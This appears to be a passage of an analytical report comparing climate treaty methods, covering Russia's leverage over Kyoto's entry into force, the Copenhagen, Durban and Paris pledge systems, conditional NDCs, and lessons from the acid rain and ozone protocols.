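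The Protocol let industrialised countries sell emission allowances they did not need. A table in the records of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, shows how large this surplus became. Between 1990 and 2008, annual carbon dioxide emissions from energy fell from 2,179 to 1,594 million tonnes in Russia and from 688 to 310 million in Ukraine, leaving the two countries a combined 963 million tonnes a year below their 1990 levels. The targets of the United States, the European Union and Japan required cuts of about 680 million tonnes from their 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. In practice those three would have had to cut more, because without new policies emissions in most of them would have risen after 1990. But a country that bought surplus allowances could meet its target without anyone making a new cut.

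Russia and Ukraine would have had a surplus even under an agreed formula. With the flat 15 per cent cut that the European Union proposed, they would still have had about 530 million tonnes to spare in 2008, more than half of the actual surplus. The common base year created most of the surplus, and the freedom to propose a zero per cent cut made it larger.

### The threshold for entry into force

The Protocol could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. During the negotiations, the small island states had wanted 30 ratifications and Switzerland 20, with no emissions threshold. Japan and Canada wanted a threshold of 75 per cent, and the developing countries wanted no more than 50. Estrada warned ministers that 75 per cent would give one country a veto,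 by which he meant the United States. He chose 55 to limit the power of any one or two countries.

In March 2001 President Bush announced that he opposed the Protocol. The official table of 1990 emissions, which the conference published with its report, covers 34 countries that together emitted 13,728 million tonnes. The United States emitted 4,957 million tonnes (36.1 per cent) and Russia 2,389 million (17.4 per cent).

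| Industrialised countries that stay out | Share of 1990 emissions left |
|---|---|
| United States | 63.9% |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% |
| United States and Japan | 55.3% |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% |
| United States, Australia and Japan | 53.2% |
| United States and the 15 EU members | 39.7% |

Without the United States, the Protocol could take effect only if the other countries staying out accounted for no more than 8.9 percentage points of the emissions counted toward entry into force. Russia's share was larger, so its refusal would have stopped the Protocol. The European Union could also have stopped it, but it wanted the treaty, so threatening to block it was of little use. Japan's share was slightly too small for a veto until Australia also stayed out. Japan's ratification then became indispensable too.

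Even with the developing countries' 50 per cent threshold, the Protocol would have needed Russia once the United States withdrew. The official table omits Ukraine, which had not submitted its emissions report in time, but including it would have raised the share of emissions from countries other than the United States and Russia only to about 49 per cent. In the final session at Kyoto, Canada was still asking for 65 per cent, a threshold at which the American withdrawal alone would have ended the Protocol.

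### What Russia obtained

The first concession concerned forests, which absorb carbon dioxide. In 2001 the parties agreed on how much credit for managing forests each industrialised country could count towards its target. Russia objected to its figure, and a conference in Marrakesh later that year considered a special ceiling. The UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001) proposed 25 million tonnes of carbon a year, and another version, *Draft decision -/CP.7*, proposed 33 million. The conference then adopted a separate decision for Russia, *Décision 12/CP.7*.

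The ceiling of 33 million tonnes of carbon a year equals 121 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 5 per cent of Russia's 1990 emissions. Russia had gained about the same amount at Kyoto by submitting a target of 0 per cent instead of the −5 per cent on Estrada's list. The drafts cite Russia's submission as the reason for the special ceiling and do not mention ratification. The concession followed the American withdrawal, so a link to Russia's new veto is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the timing.

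The next concession concerned Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which needed the European Union's agreement. The Union objected to Russia's low domestic gas prices, which it saw as a subsidy to Russian industry. In April 2004 the Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American research institute, said the Kyoto Protocol gave Russia valuable leverage in these talks. It suggested a compromise in which Russia would raise domestic gas prices by about 20 per cent a year for five to six years.

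The two sides reached a deal in Moscow on 21 May. AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004) reported that the Union had dropped its demand that Russia raise energy prices to world levels. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol*, Russia promised to raise the industrial gas price from $27 per thousand cubic metres to between $49 and $57 by 2010. The Carnegie Endowment's compromise would have raised it from the same starting price to $67 after five years and $81 after six. Russia thus got better terms than at least one informed observer had expected.

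The evidence for an exchange is stronger here than for the forest credits. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia's WTO bid*, President Putin denied that the issues were linked, but said that the Union had "met us halfway" on trade and that this was bound to help Russia's position on Kyoto. Agence Europe's *Satisfaction after agreement on WTO accession, although unlikely before 2006* (2004) reported that the Union had missed its energy aims but won a promise of faster ratification. Christopher Weafer, an analyst at a Moscow bank, said in the India Environment Portal's *Conditional support* that Russia had clearly traded one for the other.

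These reports show a political understanding but no signed exchange. Business Recorder's *Russia gets EU deal on WTO, backs Kyoto* (2004) noted that Putin said he could not guarantee ratification because parliament would decide. The Union could not deliver WTO membership alone, since Russia still needed agreements with China, Japan and the United States, according to DW's *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO*. The trade talks had lasted six years, so the Union may have had its own reasons to settle. Russia's parliament approved the Protocol later in 2004, and it took effect in February 2005.

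### Where the leverage came from

The 55 per cent threshold explains the concession Russia won in the trade deal much better than the lack of a principle for setting targets does. Even if a formula had set every country's target in 1997, the threshold and the American withdrawal would have given Russia the same veto in 2004. If the Protocol had needed only 30 ratifications, as the small island states proposed, Russia could not have stopped it by staying out.

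A veto is useful to a country only if it would not lose too much by refusing. The Carnegie Endowment observed that ratification would cost Russia nothing, since its emissions were so far below the target. By refusing, however, Russia would have lost the chance to sell its surplus allowances. The American withdrawal had made Russia's consent indispensable and, by removing a large potential buyer, had also reduced what Russia would lose by refusing.

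The lack of a principle mattered more in 1997. Russia weakened its target by submitting a different number, without having to justify it or change anyone else's. Under a formula, it would have had to get a rule adopted that also applied to others, or openly ask for an exception. It might still have succeeded, because any country could refuse to sign. But Australia, Poland and Hungary also took weaker targets than the chair proposed, and an individual veto cannot explain this because none of them produced enough emissions to block the treaty alone.

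Both causes probably contributed to the forest credits. The threshold gave the other parties a reason to satisfy Russia, and individual ceilings made it easy to raise one country's figure without changing the others. An agreed rule would have made such an exception more conspicuous but not impossible. The UN budget, for example, has an agreed rule for sharing costs but still caps any one member's share at 22 per cent.

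Sari finds that developing countries secured only some voluntary pledges of money for adapting to climate change. He blames divisions among them, particularly between oil exporters and small islands. They also could not make the threat that Russia could, because their emissions did not count towards the 55 per cent.

The American withdrawal complicates the argument that pledges win participation. The United States left even though it had submitted its own figure, which was stronger than the one the chair had asked for. Bush said he opposed the Protocol because it exempted developing countries and would harm the American economy. *The “top-down” Kyoto Protocol* adds that the treaty clearly never had a chance of approval in the US Senate. Letting the American delegation choose its own target could not secure ratification when the Senate objected to the rest of the treaty.

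## Negotiation history: conditional pledges and parallel tracks from Copenhagen to Paris

The Kyoto targets expired at the end of 2012. A successor agreement had to include the United States and the large developing countries, whose emissions were growing fast. During eight years of talks, governments largely gave up negotiating one another's targets and let each country choose its own.

### Rival methods after Bali

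From 2007 the parties negotiated in two groups at the same time. The first had worked since 2005 on new Kyoto targets for the industrialised countries. The Bali Action Plan of 2007 added a second under the 1992 climate convention, which the United States had ratified. According to Sterk (2010), in *Global Climate*, the second group dealt in practice with American commitments, action by developing countries, and the money and technology to support that action.

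The European Union and the developing countries wanted to agree on a total cut for the industrialised countries, then share it out among them according to responsibility and capability. The usual benchmark was a cut of 25 to 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020, a range given by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body. The United States wanted each country to decide its own level of effort and report it internationally.

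The two camps were different when the talks turned to developing countries' own obligations. The convention's main principle for sharing the effort is "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries must act but do not all have the same obligations. Rajamani (2013) points out in *Differentiation in the Emerging Climate Regime* that governments never agreed on a formula for it. Kyoto had applied it through a fixed list that gave targets to the industrialised countries and none to the rest.

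In 2008 several rich countries proposed objective criteria for sorting countries instead. Australia, Japan and Turkey suggested income per head, and Canada added growth rates and the cost of cutting emissions. Australia pointed out that six developing countries among the 15 largest emitters had a higher income per head than Ukraine, which had a Kyoto target. The G-77, the developing countries' negotiating group, rejected any such sorting, arguing that the list reflected historical and moral responsibility as well as present wealth. Rajamani adds that many of its members feared losing their unity and the leverage it gave them.

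The Bali plan already left room for pledges. To bring the United States back, it let developed countries take on "commitments or actions", which did not have to include emission targets.

### The Copenhagen Accord

Negotiators had not settled these differences when about 120 leaders arrived in Copenhagen in December 2009. The Danish hosts gathered between 25 and 30 countries, depending on the account, to draft a short political text. *Copenhagen and beyond* (Harmeling, Kreft et al., 2010) reports that the drafters removed both the mid-term global goals and the 25 to 40 per cent range for industrialised countries. Britain accused China of vetoing mandatory cuts, according to Insurance Journal (2009), though Britain had an interest in blaming someone else for the outcome.

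Some developing countries also opposed a 2050 target that would have applied only to rich countries. Harmeling and colleagues suggest they may have done so because others could have used it to calculate the developing countries' share. Suppose rich and developing countries each emit 50 units and the world agrees to halve the total. If rich countries then promise to cut their emissions by 80 per cent, they keep 10 units and leave 40 for developing countries, which must cut theirs by a fifth without having agreed to a target of their own.

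The final text of the Copenhagen Accord kept the 2°C aim and two empty appendices, one for developed countries' targets and one for developing countries' actions, which governments were to fill in by 31 January 2010. Tuvalu and other island states objected that the text was too weak, and several Latin American countries objected to the closed drafting group, so the conference only "took note" of the accord.

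The United States got the method it wanted and gave up little beyond its share of a joint funding promise. Developed countries promised to provide nearly $30 billion for 2010 to 2012 and to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020. The large developing countries put forward quantified goals, which they had long resisted, and accepted more frequent reporting with some international analysis. The European Union gave up the negotiated total. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Failure or Opportunity* (2010) judged that the outcome suited the United States and Brazil and disappointed most European countries.

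The pledges fell short of the benchmark. The industrialised countries' pledges added up to 12 to 18 per cent below 1990 levels, before any allowance for weak counting rules. The developing countries' contribution was harder to measure. Sterk reports that the UN climate secretariat put it at 28 per cent below business as usual, near the top of the 15 to 30 per cent range that researchers had suggested for these countries. But den Elzen, Hof and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluation of the Copenhagen Accord*, estimated only 7 to 10 per cent for the developing countries as a group.

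Much of the uncertainty came from China and India, which had pledged to cut emissions per unit of economic output. China offered a reduction of 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020. If its economy tripled in that time, a 45 per cent cut would still let total emissions grow by 65 per cent, and nobody knew how much they would have grown without the pledge.

### The European Union's offer of 30 per cent

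In 2007, the European Union offered to raise its 2020 emissions cut from 20 to 30 per cent below 1990 levels if other developed countries accepted comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed according to their responsibilities and capabilities. IIEA, an Irish policy institute, says the package was designed to draw ambitious commitments from other developed countries, particularly the United States.

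Others also attached conditions to their pledges. The table gives targets for 2020 as a percentage change from 1990, taken from the European Commission's draft staff paper *Unlocking Europe's potential in clean innovation and growth* (2010).

| | Lower pledge | Higher pledge | What the pledge depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | −20 | −30 | For the higher figure, a sufficiently ambitious agreement |
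| Japan | None stated | −25 | A fair framework with ambitious targets for all major economies |
| Russia | −15 | −25 | An agreement and credit for its forests |
| Australia | +13 | −11 | For the higher figure, an agreement to stabilise greenhouse gases at a low level |
| Norway | −30 | −40 | For the higher figure, cuts by major emitters in line with 2°C |
| Switzerland | −20 | −30 | For the higher figure, a comprehensive global agreement |
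| United States | −3 | −3 | Legislation pending in Congress |
| Canada | +3 | +3 | The final American target |

#### Why the Union withheld the larger cut

Journalists gave conflicting accounts of the offer at the time. Chaffin and Harvey reported that the Union withdrew it on 7 December 2009 because other countries' proposals were inadequate. The campaign group Friends of the Earth Europe said that European leaders kept it four days later. EUobserver reported that diplomats decided in January 2010 to keep it, although some member states wanted to drop it. The Union seems to have kept the offer open but declined, for the time being, to move to 30 per cent.

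The Union's official reason was that the others had not done enough. The Commission's staff compared efforts by ability to pay, early action and the emissions intensity of the economy, and thought on all three that the United States should do more than the Union. But the United States had pledged to cut emissions to 17 per cent below 2005 levels, while the Union's higher target was a cut of about 24 per cent. Den Elzen and colleagues, using several rules for sharing effort, also found the American pledge comparatively weak, along with those of Canada, Russia and Ukraine. The Union therefore needed a principle of comparable effort to judge whether others had met its condition, which the other parties had never accepted.

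The Union also had internal reasons to hold back. Eco-Business' *Snubbed in Copenhagen, EU weighs climate options* reported that all member states had to agree to a move to 30 per cent, and some already disliked the 20 per cent target. Officials feared that if the package were reopened, industries hurt by the recession would try to weaken it. According to DW's *Climate priorities*, the French minister Jean-Louis Borloo argued that a 30 per cent target would give European firms a first-mover advantage, while Italy opposed raising the target. In October 2010 ministers agreed to keep studying the options and revisit them the following spring, according to the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010). The Union never adopted the 30 per cent target for 2020. Given these divisions, other governments had reason to doubt that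 it would have done so even if they had met its terms.

#### Whether the offer moved anyone

There is little sign that the Union's conditional offer led other countries to offer more. Sterk writes that industrialised countries' offers "did not move a single inch" during the conference, and most of the later submissions repeated earlier ones. Iceland doubled its target from 15 to 30 per cent, but as part of a joint effort with the Union and on similar conditions. Norway and Switzerland made offers like the Union's, but their climate policies were already close to the Union's. Many countries did announce national targets before the conference, which Sterk attributes to the Copenhagen deadline. The Union's offer may also have contributed, but there is not enough evidence to separate the two effects.

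In the clearest case of one country following another, Canada weakened its pledge from a 3 per cent cut to a 3 per cent increase to match the American target. Den Elzen and colleagues also warned that if the American climate bill failed, other countries could lower their pledges, adding as much as 2.8 billion tonnes to emissions in 2020.

The Union's offer of an extra ten percentage points was worth about 557 million tonnes a year. To match the Union's higher target relative to 2005, the United States would have had to cut about 480 million tonnes more than it had pledged. The size of the offer does not explain its failure. The American government could not promise the additional cut without Congress, which had not yet passed even the weaker target.

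The pledges also depended on one another, with Canada's tied to that of the United States, and Japan's and the Union's tied to those of all the major economies. Heitzig and colleagues propose exact conditions, but the Copenhagen conditions used words such as "comparable", "fair" and "ambitious", and each country decided for itself whether the others had met them.

Vague conditions make it hard to say who kept a pledge. In *Revisiting Copenhagen climate mitigation targets*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) found that 12 of 34 countries, including Japan, missed their Copenhagen targets. But Japan could argue that the condition on its pledge was never met.

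Even if every government had considered its conditions met, the additional cut in emissions would have been modest. Den Elzen and colleagues estimated that world emissions would reach 50.1 billion tonnes in 2020 under the lower pledges and 48.7 billion under the higher ones. A path consistent with limiting warming to 2°C required 44 to 46 billion.

### A condition that worked at Durban

The 2010 Cancún conference brought the Copenhagen pledges into the UN process. It listed developed countries' targets and developing countries' actions in separate paragraphs with almost identical wording. Rajamani considers this parallel treatment a success for the United States, which wanted obligations of the same legal kind for all large emitters.

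A year later, at Durban, the European Union offered to accept new Kyoto targets, which other countries wanted, if the conference set a deadline for a legally binding agreement covering all countries. Japan, Russia and Canada had refused to take part in a second Kyoto period, so the Protocol's survival depended mainly on the Union. Brazil, China and India replied that extending Kyoto was already a legal duty and should not be used as a bargaining tool.

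Most developing countries nevertheless dropped their resistance. Rajamani, who attended as a consultant to the UN secretariat, attributes this to pressure from the Union and the small island states and to the real prospect of losing the Protocol. Until the final hours, India would accept only a "legal outcome", which could have meant a decision without binding force. It then accepted "an agreed outcome with legal force". In return, the Union agreed to the second Kyoto period.

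This condition worked better than the 30 per cent offer partly because the Union could withhold a benefit the others valued and could not easily obtain elsewhere. The others could also meet its terms immediately by agreeing to a text, whereas a larger American target needed a law. Still, the Union obtained only a promise to negotiate and had to accept ambiguous wording. In return it took on targets in a Protocol likely to cover only 11 to 15 per cent of world emissions.

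The Durban decision did not mention equity or common but differentiated responsibilities. Developed countries would accept a reference only if the text also mentioned "contemporary economic realities", and India and others thought this would amend the convention. As a compromise, negotiators placed the new talks "under the Convention", which brought in its principles without naming them. Rajamani expected the next agreement to rely on commitments countries chose for themselves, because the politics behind Copenhagen had not changed.

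### The Paris Agreement

In 2013 governments agreed to prepare national contributions before the Paris conference, so most had announced theirs by the time they negotiated the treaty in December 2015.

The United States, which had rejected a treaty with binding targets, accepted one with binding procedures. Late in the conference its negotiators objected to a sentence saying that developed countries "shall" set absolute emission targets, and the French presidency changed the word to "should". A binding target would probably have required the consent of the US Senate. The European Union gave up internationally negotiated targets. Developing countries gave up the strict division between countries with and without targets. In return, they kept the promise of financial support and won a reference to limiting warming to 1.5°C.

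The Paris Agreement restored the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities", which the Durban decision had omitted, but qualified it with "in the light of different national circumstances". China and the United States had used the same wording in a joint announcement in 2014. Because each country interprets its own circumstances, it can use the principle to help explain its nationally determined contribution, but no one can use the principle to calculate what that contribution should be.

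The Agreement works in five-year rounds. Parties submit NDCs, report on their progress, take stock together and then submit new NDCs.

| Step | What binds a party | What the treaty leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NDC | To submit one every five years, with the information needed to understand it | The size and type of the contribution |
| Domestic action | To pursue measures aimed at achieving the NDC | Which measures to take, and whether they succeed |
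| Transparency | To report emissions and progress and undergo expert review | Some detail and frequency for developing countries that need flexibility |
| Stocktake | To assess collective progress every five years | How any one party should respond |
| Stronger NDC | To submit a new NDC informed by the stocktake | How much stronger it is |

Article 4 of the Paris Agreement obliges each party to prepare and maintain an NDC that it intends to achieve, and to pursue domestic measures towards it. A party that does both does not breach the treaty by missing its target, so Cahill-Webb (2018) goes too far in writing, in *International Environmental Governance and the Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, that NDCs become binding after ratification. Lawyers usually read the provision that each new NDC "will" go beyond the last as a strong expectation, because the treaty uses "shall" for the duty to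 submit one.

The compliance committee can take up a case if a party fails to submit an NDC or a required report, but it cannot impose penalties. The first stocktake, which ended in Dubai in 2023, found that the parties were collectively off track. It encouraged them to cover the whole economy in their next NDCs but left each to decide how much to cut emissions.

### Conditional contributions under Paris

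Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, count more than 120 countries with NDCs that explicitly depend on money or on action by others. The figure is approximate, since their appendix lists 114 countries and the passages it quotes for Benin and Venezuela contain no condition.

Unlike the European Union's conditions, nearly all of these require finance, technology or other support, and very few require other countries to cut emissions. Pakistan, for example, promised to cut its projected emissions by 15 per cent without support and 50 per cent with it, and Gambia promised 2.6 per cent without support and 49.7 per cent with it. Such pledges resemble requests for funding more than offers of reciprocal cuts.

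Aklin and colleagues tested whether conditional pledges influence public opinion, which might influence governments. In October 2021, just before the Glasgow climate conference, they ran three experiments in a survey of more than 1,000 people in each of ten large emitters, including the United States, China, India, Germany and Brazil.

In one study, respondents read that countries needed to cut emissions by an average of 30 per cent by 2030, then said how much their own country should pledge. Later they read about a foreign country's pledge, which the researchers had set relative to each person's first answer, and answered again. Someone who had chosen 30 per cent might read that the foreign country would cut emissions by 20, 30 or 40 per cent unconditionally, or that it would cut them by 20 or 30 per cent and by a further 10 if others did the same.

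Only the unconditional 40 per cent pledge raised the cut that people wanted from their own country, and only slightly. A pledge of 20 per cent plus a conditional 10 led people to prefer smaller cuts than a firm pledge of 30 did. It made no consistent difference whether respondents considered the foreign country similar to their own. The researchers left the German answers out of the combined result because, due to a coding error, German respondents did not see some versions of the pledge.

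In a second experiment, people chose which of two imaginary developing countries should have priority for climate aid. For the same total cut, they were generally less willing to support a country that made the last 10 percentage points conditional on aid. The condition helped only when the country also promised a large cut without aid, which few developing countries do. Pledges like Gambia's therefore seem poorly suited to winning support from voters in donor countries.

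People judged conditions more favourably when choosing their own country's pledge. They preferred an unconditional promise when the pledge was less ambitious, but making the last 10 points of an ambitious pledge conditional raised support by about 5 percentage points. Aklin and colleagues conclude that conditional pledges appeal mainly to voters at home, perhaps because they seem fair.

The findings concern hypothetical pledges, and the samples came from online panels that do not fully represent national populations. The findings also cover only one way a condition could work. Aklin and colleagues acknowledge that officials and interest groups may respond differently from the public. At Copenhagen, developing countries won the $100 billion promise from governments that wanted their cooperation. Sterk had already described developing countries' willingness to cut emissions as a strong bargaining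 chip, and they could use it without the help of foreign voters.

### Did pledges divide the regime?

Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009), in *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, distinguish three degrees of fragmentation by how closely institutions are linked, whether their norms conflict, and which countries support them. In synergistic fragmentation, nearly all countries belong to a core institution, and other institutions are closely linked to it. In cooperative fragmentation, the links are looser, and some important countries stay outside the core institution but still work with it. In conflictive fragmentation, rival groups of countries support institutions with incompatible rules. Biermann and colleagues give the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol as an example of cooperative fragmentation, since the United States belonged to the convention but not the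 protocol.

Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, describe a similar range from a single comprehensive institution to a scattered collection. A regime complex, their term for a set of loosely connected agreements without an overall hierarchy, falls between the two. They attribute it largely to differences in states' interests and see some advantages in it, because governments can make progress on one problem without waiting for agreement on all of them.

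The order of events suggests that division among countries was more a cause of the pledges than a result of them. The United States rejected Kyoto in 2001, and the two negotiating groups were in place by 2007, two years before the Copenhagen pledges. At Copenhagen, the drafters removed the common numbers and then left the appendices for countries to fill in. Cahill-Webb reaches a similar conclusion about Paris in a revised master's thesis. He argues that governments were under pressure to produce a treaty while their interests diverged, and that the flexibility of pledge and review let them avoid disputes they could not settle.

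The sequence does not rule out influence in the other direction. The United States was already asking for nationally determined action in 2008, and its insistence helped prevent agreement on a rule. The Copenhagen and Cancún pledges also made it easier to leave Kyoto, since Japan and Russia could refuse new Kyoto targets and still have a pledge on record. Rajamani writes that most developed countries wanted to be in the same agreement as the United States, with the same flexibility.

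Canada announced its withdrawal from Kyoto in December 2011, just after Durban, saying that returning to compliance would cost $14 billion and that the Protocol did not cover American or Chinese emissions. Both reasons would have applied without the new pledges, which probably sped up the Protocol's decline but did not start it.

Pledging also helped reunite the regime's members. The Kyoto targets had covered only industrialised countries. Cahill-Webb counted 174 ratifications of the Paris Agreement by 2018, and nearly every state has since joined. By Biermann and colleagues' criteria, this made the climate regime more synergistic. The parties still disagree about how to divide the effort, but they now do so within one treaty, submitting NDCs based on different ideas of a fair share.

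The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, even though the Agreement let it choose its own target. Its departure did not give any other country a veto like the one Russia gained over Kyoto, because the Paris Agreement had already entered into force and no longer needed parties accounting for a minimum share of global emissions.

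## Comparisons across treaties and the record of national climate pledges

The climate talks alone cannot show how much difference the choice of method made. Other environmental treaties provide more cases, including two that relied on common rules and succeeded.

### What a shared goal changes

Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025), in *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, studied treaty-wide goals such as the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit, which is specific, far more ambitious than existing policy, and not legally binding. They asked whether putting such a goal in a treaty leads governments to adopt costly policies they would not otherwise have adopted.

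They began with 696 environmental agreements on 73 issues. Of these, 371 contained a demanding objective, and in 204 the objective was specific and ambitious enough to qualify. They excluded 111 of the 204 because those agreements also set binding targets for the same purpose, and the targets could have caused any change in policy. The remaining 93 formed 18 clusters. After dropping small, local problems, they had eight clusters: climate change before Paris, ozone, acid rain, pollution from ships, sea fisheries, haze in Southeast Asia, desertification and plant pests.

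In five of the eight cases, they found no costly policy change that the goal could explain. Indonesia, for example, ratified the haze agreement only in 2014, 11 years after it took effect. Policy on oil discharges from ships changed, but most of the work on discharge limits came before the goal, and the expensive equipment rules followed a US threat to impose such rules on every tanker entering American ports. The two remaining cases were acid rain and ozone.

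For these cases, Benveniste and colleagues looked for evidence of six ways in which a goal might work.

| Causal path | How the goal would change policy | Acid rain | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic information | Governments learn what others want and coordinate | None | None |
| Expertise | Governments get scientific knowledge they lacked | None | None |
| Norms | Governments come to regard the goal as legitimate | Unlikely | None |
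| Orchestration | Companies, cities and others adopt it voluntarily | None | None |
| Mobilisation | Campaigners and voters press a reluctant government | Marginal | Possible |
| Catalysis | Willing countries do more, then draw others in through trade, aid or cheaper technology | None | Possible |

Even "possible" means only that they could not rule out the effect. At most, the goals encouraged countries that were already willing or nearly willing.

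This result is evidence against the expectation that governments will adjust their policies once they have agreed on a principle backed by science. It is weaker evidence against the narrower case for deriving each party's obligation from a rule, because the study left out the 111 agreements with binding targets and because a temperature limit does not determine what any one country must do. The study therefore tests the kind of collective goal that the Paris Agreement places above its pledges, and its result counts at least as strongly against that arrangement.

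The selection of cases also has a weakness. Under the acid rain goal, states were to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and gradually reduce it as far as possible, with no figure or date. If goals this loose count as specific, their failure is weak evidence of what a precise number might achieve.

### Acid rain: an equal cut, then a calculated one

Coal-burning power stations release sulphur dioxide, which drifts across borders and falls as acid on forests and lakes. After a general convention in 1979, a 1985 protocol required each of its 21 signatory governments to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels. The deadline was 1993, not 1995 as Benveniste and colleagues state. This was a uniform common commitment, and the signatories met it.

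Their success is weak evidence for the rule, because the equal rate mostly attracted countries that found it cheap to meet or badly wanted the result. By 1983, before negotiations on any protocol, most West European countries had committed to large reductions. Finland, Sweden and Norway were calling for cuts of 30 per cent, and Germany, Switzerland and Austria for 50 per cent. France joined them after calculating that its nuclear programme would lower its emissions. Britain, Poland and the United States refused to sign, but Britain, the largest polluter in Western Europe, still cut its emissions by more than a fifth during the 1980s.

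An equal percentage cut also does not reflect where the sulphur lands. Suppose countries P and Q each emit 100 units. The wind carries 40 of P's units and 10 of Q's to a forest that can absorb 35 without damage, so the forest receives 15 too many. If both countries cut by 30 per cent, they remove 60 units in total, and the forest receives 12 fewer from P and 3 fewer from Q, which is just enough. P could protect the forest alone by cutting 37.5 units. The total cut would be much smaller, but P would prefer the equal cut because it would only have to cut 30.

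The second sulphur protocol, signed in 1994, used this kind of calculation. Scientists mapped the critical load of ecosystems across Europe, meaning the amount of acid each could receive without significant harm. They combined the maps with data on how wind carries sulphur between countries and on what each country would pay to cut its emissions. They used a computer model to search for the cheapest set of national cuts that would close 60 per cent of the gap between actual deposition and the critical loads. Governments used the results as the starting point for negotiating national emission ceilings.

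The ceilings for 2000 ranged from 83 per cent below 1980 emissions for Germany to no cut for Greece and Portugal, with Sweden at 80 per cent below, Britain at 50 and Spain at 35. Britain also accepted an 80 per cent cut, about the cut the model had calculated for it, but only by 2010. The commitments were therefore close to principle-based, with exceptions that governments bargained for, much like the UN budget scale.

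Britain's policy had begun to change in 1986, so the better formula may not explain its participation. Benveniste and colleagues point to the end of the miners' strike, the arrival of North Sea gas, clearer scientific findings, pressure from Germany and Scandinavia, and the rise of the Green Party, which won 15 per cent of the British vote in the 1989 European elections. Gas contains little sulphur, so replacing coal with it would have cut emissions under any protocol.

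The method would also be hard to apply to climate policy. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever a country emits it, so a map of vulnerable ecosystems can't help divide up the cuts. Scientists can estimate the total cut needed, and economists can estimate where cutting is cheapest, but governments would still have to agree on who should pay.

### Ozone: a common schedule, money and trade bans

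Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in spray cans, refrigerators and industrial solvents until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from harmful solar radiation. In 1985, governments signed a general convention that both supporters and opponents of regulation regarded as symbolic. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 with a binding schedule, which the parties soon tightened.

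| Agreed at | Industrialised countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze, then a 50% cut by 1999 | The same steps ten years later |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut by 1995, phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 | Phase-out still by 2010 |

The later dates applied to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed substances per person. Eligibility therefore depended on a measurable criterion, whereas Kyoto relied on a fixed list of countries. The Montreal Protocol also lets a large enough majority tighten the schedule for substances it already covers, and the change binds every party. Under the Paris Agreement, only the party that submitted an NDC can strengthen it.

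In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol created a fund to pay the extra costs that developing countries would incur by giving up CFCs. Industrialised countries contribute according to the UN scale of assessments. China and India, which had stayed outside the protocol, joined in 1991 and 1992. Both were expected to need far more refrigeration as they grew richer, so the other parties had good reason to want them in. This gave China and India leverage, which they used to obtain better terms under a common rule.

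The trade measures required parties to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the protocol and later to stop exporting to them, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. Benveniste and colleagues say that parties never applied these provisions, although they credit them with helping to counter a black market in Russia. Every state eventually ratified the protocol. The threat of trade restrictions may have been so effective that nobody had to carry it out, or it may have made little difference because countries wanted to join anyway.

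#### How much the rule contributed

Some of the cuts required by the 1987 target of 50 per cent were easy to make. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but in Europe sprays still used more than half of all CFCs, so European countries could have met the target by banning sprays alone. This first common rule was a political compromise, set at a convenient midpoint between an American proposal to cut 95 per cent and other countries' proposals for a freeze. American officials had estimated that production of one of the two main CFCs would need to fall by much more, 85 per cent, to keep the damage to the ozone layer from growing.

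A complete phase-out was harder because in 1987 cost-effective substitutes for many industrial uses were not widely available. Benveniste and colleagues reject the popular explanation that the American manufacturer DuPont supported controls because it already had a substitute. The United States wanted a strong phase-out partly so that companies would see a market for alternatives. If that worked, the rule itself helped produce cheap substitutes, so they do not compete with it as an explanation.

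New evidence also changed governments' positions. In December 1987, Britain was leading the opposition within the European Community to a phase-out. In 1988, an international scientific panel reported that ozone losses were larger, faster and more widespread than models had predicted. Campaigners then called for a boycott of CFC sprays in Britain, and in March 1989 the British government hosted a conference where a strong consensus formed around a ban. The protocol's stated aim of eliminating the substances may have helped, but Benveniste and colleagues think the phase-out might well have happened without it.

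The strict rule did not ensure perfect compliance. China clamped down on illegal production of one CFC in 2018, five years after the emissions became detectable. Still, outsiders could detect the breach by measuring the air, without relying on China's reports.

The common schedule, the fund and the trade bans probably made the phase-out faster and more complete than separate pledges would have, since they gave companies a firm date and reluctant countries reasons to join. Nobody can say how much each contributed, because governments introduced them within a few years of one another, while the science was changing.

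### Do easy problems attract strict rules?

Comparing the success rates of treaties with binding common rules and treaties with loose commitments could be badly misleading.

Strict rules can appear more effective than pledges if governments adopt them mainly for easier problems. Suppose there are 100 environmental problems, half of them easy and half hard, and governments solve 80 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones whatever type of treaty they use. If they adopt strict rules for 40 easy problems and 10 hard ones, they solve 34 of those 50, or 68 per cent. They solve only 16 of the 50 problems left to pledges, or 32 per cent. The success rate is more than twice as high under strict rules, even though the type of treaty has no effect.

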